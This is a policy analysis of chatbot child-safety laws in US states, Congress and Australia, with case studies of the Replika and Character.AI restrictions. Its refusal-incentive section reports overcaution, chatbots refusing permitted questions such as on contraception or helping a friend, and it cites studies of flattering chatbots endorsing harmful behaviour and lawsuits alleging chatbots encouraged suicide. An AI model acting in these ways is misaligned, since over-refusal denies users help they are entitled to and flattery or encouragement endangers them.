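A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother alleged that the chatbot, on the AI companion platform Character.AI, had encouraged him. Character.AI and Google settled her wrongful death suit in January 2026 (Browning, *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, 2026). Plaintiffs in New York, Texas and Colorado had brought similar suits against the two companies.

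Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after OpenAI's ChatGPT allegedly coached him (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). Some cases concern adults, including a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mentally ill man in Connecticut to kill his mother and himself.

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS). Kentucky and Pennsylvania then sued Character.AI in 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI. Pennsylvania's complaint concerns a chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist.

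A settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death. JCOTS found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause such harm across the population, but it thought the individual cases were serious enough to justify legislation. Any law will affect many people who are in no danger. In surveys cited by JCOTS, 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots, and 14 percent of adults used them for companionship or emotional support. A 2025 study found that one in eight adolescents used them for mental health advice, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF.

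### What the state laws require

New York's law came first, in November 2025. It covers AI companions, which it defines as systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

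The table compares these two laws, as described in Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025), with Adam's Law, California's second chatbot law.

| | New York | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027, most duties from July 2027 |
| Crisis duty | Detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer users to crisis services | Refer minors to crisis services; do more if a threat is credible and imminent |
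| Reminders that the user is talking to an AI | At the start and every three hours | Every three hours for known minors; for others, a notice if they could be misled | Periodic for minors |
| Who can sue | Attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured, for at least $1,000 per violation | Prosecutors, for up to $5,000 or $15,000 per child; harmed children and their parents, for actual damages |

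Governors signed 16 chatbot bills in the first seven months of 2026, many of them modelled on SB 243. All the laws compared in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) require crisis referral, but its scope varies. Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island include threats to other people. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. Some states protect minors only if the company knows or should know their age, while others avoid age checks by applying the same restrictions to everyone.

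### How California arrived at Adam's Law

California lawmakers first passed a stricter bill, *AB 1064* (2025), which would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit exchanges. Developers cannot know in advance how a chatbot will answer, so hardly any company could have promised to meet that standard. The safest response for companies would have been to shut out minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but promised to work on another.

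OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored the vetoed bill, then proposed a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The legislature instead passed Adam's Law, 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, with OpenAI's support.

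From July 2027, companies that admit minors must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, publish a safety policy and maintain a crisis protocol. By default, a minor can use a company's companion chatbots for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbots cannot draw on earlier conversations except for limited purposes such as the child's safety. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The daily limit has no exception for conversations about a crisis, so a 17-year-old whose parents have not linked an account could run out of time during such a conversation.

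If a child's threat of suicide or self-harm seems credible and imminent, the company has to alert a linked parent or else connect the child directly with a crisis line, according to the full text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents, but notice becomes mandatory, where practicable, only once the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

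Notifying a parent could save a child's life. It could also lead some teenagers to keep quiet, because the company must warn those with linked accounts that it may tell a parent about a risk. The crisis protocol does not require a company to notify a parent if doing so could seriously harm the child, but a teenager cannot be sure the company will judge this correctly. Nobody can measure either effect before the duty begins.

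Read on its text alone, Adam's Law also appears to leave a gap in California's protections for minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes the parts of SB 243 that apply to known minors, including break reminders and measures against sexually explicit content, but most of the replacements start six months after the law takes effect. The crisis protocol for users of all ages continues during that time.

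### Proposals in Congress

Congress had enacted no chatbot safety law by mid-November 2026. In June, the House passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, give minors crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours. Several senators had called the House package "toothless" before a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own in August, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Some of the Senate bills cover chatbots. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the committee approved one of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, unanimously.

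Among other proposals, the GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification to enforce the ban. The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June, would instead set federal standards for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If Congress passed such an override in time, parts of Adam's Law might never apply. Mollenkamp reports that in November senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defense bill.

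### Why a company may refuse a question it should answer

A company can pay heavily for a dangerous answer but receives only a small part of the benefit of a good one. Let g be what it gains from answering a certain type of question, p the chance that an answer leads to a lawsuit, and L the cost of that lawsuit, including legal fees and bad publicity. The company does better by refusing if

p × L > g

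The user's gain from the answer, v, is missing from this condition. If H is the harm behind each lawsuit, refusing is better for everyone taken together only if

p × H > g + v

Suppose teenagers ask a chatbot what to say to a friend who has talked about suicide. In this invented example, each answer earns the company 10 cents, mostly by keeping the user as a customer, and is worth $2 to the teenager. A lawsuit costs the company $5 million, which equals the harm that led to it.

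The company earns $5 million from 50 million answers, which is the cost of one lawsuit, so it will refuse a question if it expects more than one lawsuit per 50 million answers. But the company and its users together gain $2.10 from each answer, so answering is worthwhile unless it leads to more than one lawsuit per 2.4 million answers. If the lawsuit rate is between those two, the company refuses a question it should answer.

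In the same model, a company can also make the opposite mistake and answer questions it should refuse. The harm a death does to a family is far greater than the amount of most settlements. If H is $50 million, answering is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 24 million answers leads to a lawsuit. A company that expects to pay $1 million per lawsuit will keep answering until it expects one lawsuit per 10 million answers. More liability would then improve its decisions. Whether a law produces over-refusal therefore depends on how much liability companies already face and how dangerous the questions are.

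Competition also limits refusals. If one teenager in 50 cancels a subscription worth $30 after a refusal, each refusal costs the company an average of 60 cents. That loss could outweigh the legal risk of answering, although it is smaller when users don't pay or when rival companies refuse the same questions.

### How the wording of a law moves the threshold

The amounts here are the same as in the first version of the example: an answer earns the company 10 cents, and a lawsuit costs $5 million. The lawsuit rates below are also invented.

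| Legal position | Answers per lawsuit | Expected cost per answer | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special law | 100 million | 5 cents | Answer |
| Vague duty with private lawsuits | 20 million | 25 cents | Refuse |
| Same duty with a safe harbour | 100 million | 5 cents | Answer |

A vague duty raises a company's expected liability because it cannot tell which answers a court will later penalize. New York requires a "reasonable" protocol for detecting an "expression" of self-harm, but Davis Polk notes that the law does not define either term beyond requiring referral to crisis services. A teenager who writes "I can't do this anymore" may be thinking of self-harm or complaining about homework. JCOTS sees a similar problem in other states, where no agency has both the technical expertise and the authority to clarify the rules.

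Adam's Law is also vague in places, such as its requirement that companies take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. A jury might decide that a chatbot that listened patiently for an hour was manipulative, even if the child found it helpful. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version, and defining harm was among their concerns (CalChamber, *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119*, 2026).

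A chatbot company has more reason to restrict a whole subject if its liability grows with the number of users injured than if it faces a capped daily fine. New York's maximum fine of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year, however many conversations go wrong. Under SB 243, a faulty protocol that injured 10,000 users could cost a company at least $10 million if each user had one valid claim.

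Adam's Law limits private claims more tightly. A child must have suffered actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. But prosecutors could seek up to $50 million for a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm, including psychological harm and invasions of privacy. The final law limits this requirement to suicide and self-harm. Lawmakers also removed punitive damages as a remedy and changed a duty to mitigate "any risk" of statements promoting suicide to "any material risk". In the model, these changes lower p or L and so give companies less reason to refuse.

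A safe harbour protects a company that follows specified steps from liability, even if harm later occurs. This can reduce over-refusal, but it also weakens the incentive to prevent dangerous answers that the steps miss. Adam's Law has no safe harbour that broad. It requires reasonable measures, so a single bad answer does not automatically break the law, but its duties add to those in other laws. A company that complies with every clause could still face an ordinary negligence suit, and Section 230 may not protect it because its own system generated the answer.

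### What a chatbot may still tell a child

Chatbots can still lawfully answer most of the questions that worry critics. The table compares some subjects with the outputs that Adam's Law requires companies to prevent.

| Subject | What the company must take measures to prevent | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Encouragement, and statements that promote either | Support, and advice on helping a friend |
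| Abuse, neglect and bullying | Discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult | Age-appropriate information, which the law expressly permits |
| Drugs and alcohol | Encouraging a child to use them | Information about risks |
| Sex | Obscene or abusive material, and simulated romance | Information about contraception or infections |
| Illness | Attempts to diagnose or treat, except by regulated medical devices | General information about health |

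A chatbot that refuses to explain contraception to a 16-year-old is therefore doing more than the law requires. The express permission for questions about abuse is useful because it shows a cautious lawyer that an answer is allowed. The law has no similar sentence about drugs or sexual health, so companies have to infer permission from what the law does not prohibit.

The rule on illness is harder to apply. A girl who describes weeks of sadness and asks whether she might be depressed wants something close to a diagnosis. The chatbot can describe common symptoms and suggest a doctor, but a company may find it cheaper to send every such question straight to a referral. (Illinois and Nevada restrict AI in mental health care more directly.)

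### Referral and silence

Defenders of these laws can fairly reply that they require a referral, and that neither New York's law nor Adam's Law orders a chatbot to stop talking to someone in distress. A chatbot can give a crisis line's number and continue the conversation. Even ITIF, which opposes time limits and age checks for all users, supports the referral duty as a way for children to find mental health resources. OpenAI, which has to apply Adam's Law, says it combines strong protections with continued access to useful tools, according to Lecher.

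The reply is weaker for SB 243. The law requires a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", which could cover a sympathetic and accurate answer as well as an incitement. According to Davis Polk, companies must also report their measures to stop chatbots from engaging with users about suicidal ideation. A company that takes this literally will cut conversations short. Adam's Law refers more narrowly to statements that promote suicide or self-harm, but it leaves SB 243's broader wording in place for users of every age.

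Even if a law permits a full answer, the company's cheapest choice may be to give only the number of a crisis line. Under the vague duty in the example above, a full answer earns 10 cents and has an expected cost of 25 cents, so the company loses 15 cents. Giving only the number earns nothing but avoids the risk. Ignoring the message would be much more expensive, with an expected cost of $10 if one ignored message in 100 led to a $1,000 claim.

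The referral duty is a real achievement because it gives companies a strong reason not to stay silent, but it gives them no reason to say more than the minimum. A child can sue under Adam's Law if a missing referral causes harm, but not if the chatbot gives her a telephone number and declines to discuss anything else. The number may be the most important part of the answer for someone in immediate danger. It is less useful to a teenager who wants to know how to support a friend, or who has already called and is waiting for an appointment.

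### Deciding who is a child

Stricter rules for minors also affect adults whom a company mistakes for minors. In 2026 OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT, using signals such as account age and the times of day when someone is active. Users judged to be minors get more content filters. An adult misjudged as a minor has to verify their age with a selfie, according to ITIF.

A system that usually tells adults from minors correctly can still mistake many adults for minors, because most users are adults. If a chatbot has a million users, including 100,000 minors, and its system classifies 90 percent of each group correctly, it will mistake 90,000 adults for minors.

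| | Restricted version | Adult version |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Adults | 90,000 | 810,000 |

Half the people in the restricted version are adults. The company could catch more of the 10,000 missed minors by treating more doubtful cases as children, but it would then restrict more adults. A single accuracy figure would not show this trade-off, so a useful disclosure would give separate error rates for minors missed and adults wrongly restricted.

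Adam's Law requires companies either to determine each user's age or to apply the children's protections to everyone. In apps, they will mostly rely on an age bracket from the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age when someone sets up the account. Eichen and Leong explain that a different standard applies when this signal cannot establish the user's age, such as when someone uses a chatbot in a web browser. For those cases, California's draft rules accept facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement of their age.

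A company can also exclude minors altogether. It then has to determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but it is exempt from most of the law's other duties. Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, still has to determine ages, so Forlini's report that it negotiated its way out of the bill overstates the exemption.

COPPA gave social networks a similar choice, and most banned under-13s rather than obtain parental consent. A small company might decide that risk assessments, parental controls and possible lawsuits cost more than its teenage users are worth. Large companies have more to lose by turning teenagers away, and OpenAI's support for the law suggests that it intends to keep its teenage users. Until 2032, the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its independent audits, which removes one reason for small companies to turn teenagers away.

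### Measuring refusals and dangerous answers

A test made up only of dangerous requests gives a perfect score to a chatbot that refuses everything, and a test made up only of harmless questions gives one to a chatbot that answers everything. A fair test needs both, including pairs that look alike, such as a request for encouragement to self-harm and a request for help in stopping. It should also distinguish responses that only refer the user elsewhere from those that also answer the question. It should include long conversations as well as single questions, because the lawsuits concern relationships that developed over time.

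Outsiders have had little evidence for judging the safety of commercial chatbots. In August 2026 JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing, incident reporting and effective safeguards for these products. ITIF's report predicts that vague duties will make it harder to reach helpful material on suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. This is plausible and fits the model above, but the prediction is based on incentives, not on a measured rate of refusals.

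Some experiments have examined the opposite problem, chatbots that are too agreeable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people recruited online did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot also made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel.

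The study concerned flattery and personal conflicts, so its figure cannot be used as the rate of dangerous answers about suicide or drugs. But users trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to use them again, which in the model raises g for the answers that may do damage. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to agree with users as well as a legal reason to refuse them. A law that only discouraged refusals would not change the commercial incentive to agree.

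### Whether a law caused the change

Even a well-measured rise in refusals would be hard to attribute to a law. The main events came within a few months of one another:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Attorneys general of 44 states warn AI companies about children's safety |
| September 2025 | The FTC opens an inquiry into AI companions |
| November 2025 | New York's law takes effect; OpenAI faces five wrongful death suits |
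| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI and Google settle the Florida case |

A company that made its chatbot more cautious that winter could have been responding to any of these, to the publicity around them or to its own staff. The lawsuits did not depend on the new statutes, and a single wrongful death case may worry a company more than SB 243's minimum of $1,000. Companies also changed policies without a specific legal order. Meta, for example, barred teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves.

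A difference-in-differences study could help measure a law's effect if chatbots behaved differently in different states. Researchers could send the same questions from accounts in states with and without a law, before and after it took effect. Eating disorders offer a promising test, because Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to them in their crisis protocols and most other states do not. If referrals for eating disorders rose only in those two states, their laws would be the likely cause. But the comparison would miss the effect if a company changed its chatbot's answers nationwide at once.

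From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The first reports should therefore cover 2026, when SB 243 was already in force, so they will lack a baseline from before the law. A high number could mean that a chatbot recognises people in danger, that it has more users, or that it refers people to crisis services whenever they mention sadness. The reports would be more informative if companies also had to state how often the chatbot answered the user's question after making a referral.

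## Replika and Character.AI: what users did when companion chatbots were restricted

Some companies have responded to legal pressure by removing a popular feature or shutting out a group of users. Replika's chatbots stopped engaging in erotic role-play in February 2023, just after Italy's data protection authority acted against its developer. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Users grieved in both cases, and small developers with weaker safeguards recruited some of those who left Character.AI. The reactions of Replika's users are fairly well documented, but nobody has counted how many teenagers moved from Character.AI to riskier services.

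### Italy's order against Replika

Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, gives each user a virtual companion that can act as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In early 2023 it had 2 million users, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). About 250,000 of them paid, typically $69.99 a year, for extras that included a romantic relationship.

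On February 2, 2023, the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited press reports that the app exposed "minors and emotionally fragile people" to unsuitable sexual content. According to the Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the app had asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block those who said they were children. Luka responded by blocking the app in Italy.

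At about the same time, Replika's chatbots worldwide began to turn down sexual advances. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that this had nothing to do with the order. In The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, she says Luka had been working on the filters long before the order. Luka had another reason to act, because users had complained in January that their chatbots made unwanted sexual advances, and one man said his had continued a rape scene after he told it to stop, according to Vice.

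The timing still suggests that the order played a part. Users noticed the change shortly after the Garante announced its order, and Luka faced a possible fine of €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. In a letter to the Garante on March 31, Luka listed its limits on sexual conversations among the steps it had taken since the order. The letter is not conclusive, because a company that wants a ban lifted will present any helpful change as a response to it. The order probably hastened a change that Luka was already considering.

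To the extent that Luka was responding to the order, it did more than the order required. Adults in other countries lost a feature that the order did not forbid. The order covered only Italy, where Luka had already blocked all users, and much of the Garante's case concerned the lack of age checks.

### Grief after the update

Many users felt they had lost a companion. A 47-year-old man in Denver, who had "married" his chatbot in the app, told Reuters that the chatbot was "a shell of her former self" and that he could not explain his grief to anyone around him. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines. In late March, Luka let users who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version. Kuyda admitted that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful", according to TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back*.

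In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) measured the reaction on Reddit. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums from January and February 2023, and used language models to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral. They also searched for expressions of mental health problems, such as "I feel alone".

| | Before February 3 | From February 3 |
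|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point in the same weeks of 2022, so a seasonal explanation is unlikely. No similar rise followed an unrelated Replika update in June 2023.

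The fivefold increase in posts about mental health is less certain, because the baseline is only four posts. If each post is treated as independent, the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to fourteenfold, given sampling error alone. Some of the increase may also have come from upset users who had rarely posted before. The posts cannot show how many of Replika's 2 million users became ill, or for how long, and the data end before Luka restored the old version.

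But the distress was mostly about the chatbot. The researchers read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and 32 of those 34 linked the struggles to changes in Replika.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI systems, presents the fivefold increase as causal evidence, but De Freitas and colleagues call that part of their study correlational. Their causal evidence comes from experiments in which people imagined a change. In one, 320 users of companion apps rated how much they would mourn on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 8 if an update changed nothing, 51 if it made their companion cold and uninterested in them, and 39 if the company then let them return to the old version. This is good evidence that people expect such a change to hurt and expect a way back to help somewhat, but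 people often misjudge how they will feel.

The researchers also surveyed 101 users recruited from Replika forums. These users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. Such forums attract the most devoted users, so the result may not hold for the many people who try the app and then stop using it.

Opponents of restrictions can cite this grief as a harm the restriction caused, while supporters can cite it as a sign that the product had made people dependent on it. An analysis of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, summarised in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), supports the second view, since it found users who felt they had to look after their Replika's needs and emotions. Both views can be right. A dependent user may be better off a year after losing the companion but still be in danger in the week it disappears, so it matters how the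 companion is removed as well as whether it is.

Some of the people hurt were probably among the "emotionally fragile" people the Garante wanted to protect, since many used the app to cope with depression or trauma. If the order caused the change, it backfired for them. But the man in Denver met a woman online who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two began to support each other, so the loss did not leave everyone more isolated.

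### The Italian fine

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka added an age check at registration, a waiting period for anyone who failed it, and other safeguards. Luka promised that its paid version in Italy would offer romance without sexual content.

In its final decision, dated April 10, 2025, the Garante found that Luka had broken EU data protection law by operating without any age verification and by failing to explain properly how it used people's data. It fined Luka €5 million, according to *AI*, a summary from the EU's data protection board (EDPB). It also found that the new age check still had faults and gave Luka 30 days to fix them.

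An appeal was pending when the Garante published the decision, and a court may overturn the fine. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, largely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land.

The Garante's order led Replika, an app with sexual content, to add an age check. But there are no figures on how many children used Replika before or after the order, or on what Italian users did while the app was blocked.

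### Why Character.AI closed its chats to teenagers

Character.AI lets people talk to more than 10 million characters, most of them invented by other users or borrowed from popular culture. On October 29, 2025, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by November 25. The change affected about 10 percent of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The company cited news reports, questions from regulators, and doubts about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It also faced several lawsuits and an FTC inquiry. No American law required the change at the time, so the case is evidence of how a company responds to legal pressure and how users respond to a ban, not of a particular law's effects.

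Unlike Replika, Character.AI tried to soften the loss. It first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then gradually lowered the limit. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that a few of the heaviest users got several more weeks of hour-long chats with their existing characters. The company also listed mental health resources and other forums for teenagers, and minors could still make videos and stories with the characters.

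Many teenagers were still upset. A 13-year-old said she was losing her memories with the bots, and another teenager had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were unavailable, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families suing the company, called the ban a good first step. But she also complained, in Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025), that the company had not addressed the psychological impact of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. A bioethicist at Berkeley feared that some would harm themselves and asked California to issue a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

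No study has tested these predictions. Researchers have not repeated the Replika analysis for Character.AI, so it is unknown whether distress rose when the chats ended or whether the gradual approach helped. It is also unknown how many teenagers slept better, saw more of their friends or were spared a dangerous conversation.

The ban also ended harmless uses. Researchers who had studied young users argue in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) that it stopped creative and playful experiments along with the risky conversations.

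### Where the teenagers went

Nobody has published figures on how many of the teenagers who lost their chats stopped using companions, claimed to be adults or moved to another service.

Some teenagers probably stayed on Character.AI after it banned minors from its character chats. The company judges age partly by the kinds of characters a person chooses, according to TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, so a 16-year-old who chooses the kinds adults choose may pass as an adult. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes its age limits as weakly enforced and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still get in.

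Other users moved to different apps. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes how teenagers on Reddit pleaded for alternatives after the ban, and developers of small companion apps replied with advertisements for their own. One developer said he was trying to profit from the departures and that his core users were 16 to 25. Another said his first 10,000 users came largely from Character.AI's online communities and a few paid influencers, and that his app later reached 100,000 users.

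These figures show that some users switched to other apps, but not how many. They come from the developers themselves, and the app with 100,000 users collected no data on age. Even if all of those users were minors shut out of Character.AI, they would make up only 5 percent of the 2 million affected. But there are dozens of similar apps, as well as several large services with few restrictions. British users make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to 110 companion sites, according to an analysis cited by the Bureau. Without a comparable figure from before November 2025, that total cannot show what the ban changed.

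Among posts in teenage forums that named an AI product, *What Parents Can See* (2026) found that 62 percent named Character.AI, while the smaller companion apps it listed each accounted for less than 3 percent. The count would have to be done both before and after the ban to show whether users moved to other apps. The same study found that parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often as teenagers did. If a child moves to an obscure app, a parent may be even less likely to recognise it.

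Tracking software like Ofcom's could settle much of this if researchers followed the same teenagers before and after a ban.

### Apps and models beyond a law's reach

The apps that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism examined were often worse than the service teenagers had left. Many required only a ticked box as proof of age. Some offered characters built around incest, coercion or self-harm, including one that was looking for a suicide partner. One developer told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but he could read every message and see the photos they uploaded. According to a presentation by Robb of Common Sense Media, about a quarter of teenagers who use AI companions have shared personal information with one, so many could lose their privacy this way.

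A regulator may not know that an app run by one person exists. British campaigners told the Bureau that small companion services were escaping oversight under the Online Safety Act.

Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. Their developers publish the numerical parameters that make the model work, so anyone can download and run a copy. Users can remove the safeguards from their copy, and the original developer cannot recall it. One app in the Bureau's investigation let users connect such altered models, which the app's developer said would "pretty much say anything".

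A person who runs a model on a home computer gains some privacy, since no developer can read the conversation. But no company can refer the user to a crisis line, notify a parent or correct a dangerous pattern of answers. Laws such as SB 243 regulate companies that offer a chatbot, so they have little effect on a private copy.

Large companies can count the people at risk. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than a million conversations involving suicide every week. A user who moves to a private model is no longer counted, so a company's figures could improve while that person's situation gets worse.

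No one has measured how often altered models give dangerous answers to people in distress, or how many teenagers use them. Mainstream companions are a poor benchmark because Common Sense Media's testers obtained harmful advice from them, including suggestions about self-harm, and easily drew out sexual exchanges even on platforms marketed to teenagers. Moving to an unregulated service is likely to increase the danger by an unknown amount.

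### Why changing chatbots differs from changing websites

A companion chatbot is harder to replace than a pornography site. It may store years of conversations with the user, who may also have paid for a subscription. Some companies design their apps to strengthen users' attachment. The Bureau reports that De Freitas analysed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most downloaded companion apps and found that 37.4 percent of the apps' replies used emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt.

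But users are attached to the persona rather than the company, so the attachment stops keeping them on a service once the service changes or removes the persona. As an invented example, suppose a user values her companion at 10 points and a rival at 7, and that the lost memories and effort of starting again would take away 4 points. Moving is then worth 3 points to her, compared with 10 for staying.

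| Situation | Value of staying | Value of moving | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 3 | Stay |
| The company removes one feature | 6 | 3 | Stay |
| The company removes the companion | 0 | 3 | Move |
| The same, but rivals are harder to reach, so that moving costs 8 | 0 | −1 | Stop |

With a website, she would lose almost nothing by starting again elsewhere. Moving would be worth 7 to her, so she would leave as soon as the first site's value fell to 6. In this model, a mild restriction drives away fewer companion users than website users, but a complete ban can still send companion users elsewhere if starting again with a substitute is easy enough.

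The model needs one correction for Replika. The chatbot's whole personality seemed to users to change, not just one feature, so the value of staying may have fallen much further than Luka expected. Even so, the company does not appear to have lost most of its customers. It reported 500,000 paying subscribers in July 2023, twice the number in March (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). These totals are only weak evidence of loyalty, because new subscribers could have replaced people who left, and by July earlier users could have their former companions back.

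Teenagers on Character.AI may find it easier to switch to another service. They can talk to any number of characters, and another app can imitate a famous one from a film or cartoon. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of the platform's Reddit forums, lists among its themes users moving to other services and helping one another do so. However, a copied character will not remember the old conversations, which was the loss the 13-year-old described.

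People are less attached to general-purpose assistants than to companion chatbots. They move easily between assistants, according to traffic data in EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out*. No comparable data exist for companions, so researchers have to infer the strength of users' attachment from what users say.

### Australia's rules for AI companions

Australia has regulated companion chatbots separately from its social media ban. Under codes that took effect on March 9, 2026, chatbots and other online services must keep under-18s from pornography, extreme violence and material on self-harm and eating disorders, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to The Star's *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026). Industry bodies drafted the codes, and the regulator, eSafety, enforces them (eSafety, 2026). The codes restrict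 content, so a 15-year-old may still talk to a companion that blocks this material. They also require services to provide crisis and mental health information.

Many companies were slow to prepare. A Reuters review of 50 popular text-based AI products found that only nine had introduced or announced age checks, according to Dear Hueman. In October 2025 the regulator had also demanded information from four companion services, most of which relied on users to state their own age. By March 2026 they had responded in different ways:

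- Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians and removed chat for under-18s.
- Chai stopped offering free chat and began to require a paid subscription.
- Nomi promised further age checks.
- The fourth service withdrew from Australia.

eSafety considers these positive developments. They probably made the four services harder for children to use, but the regulator's notices may not deserve all the credit. Character.AI announced its worldwide ban 13 days after it received one, when it was already facing American lawsuits. The withdrawal also shut out adults, whom the codes allow to see such material once they have proved their age. And a child who cannot pay for one companion may look for a free one with fewer safeguards. The regulator has not published figures on where the users of these services went.

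Australia has responded to users switching to rival apps by pressuring the companies that lead people to those apps. The regulator warned in March that it could act against app stores and search engines. In November 2026 Apple removed the companion app Talkie from its App Store, and days later Talkie blocked web users in Australia and Britain, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026). This pressure makes a rival harder to find, as in the last row of the table, and it can work on an app whose owner would ignore a fine, but it cannot remove a model that someone has already downloaded.

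Fraser and colleagues approve of Australia's age limits and strict accountability but think its code does too little about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The lower house of parliament has since passed an amendment to the Digital Duty of Care Bill that would require services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate intimacy and encourage dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment would not ban children from using chatbots, so a company could comply by changing how a companion behaves. If the change happened overnight, children who were already attached might react as Replika's users did.

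## Bans on AI therapy and the loss of a place to ask for help

Several American states have banned AI therapy to protect people with mental health problems from unqualified advice. The bans mostly affect apps that present themselves as therapy, but many people take the same problems to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who loses a specialised app may therefore turn to a chatbot not designed for treatment.

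### What Illinois banned

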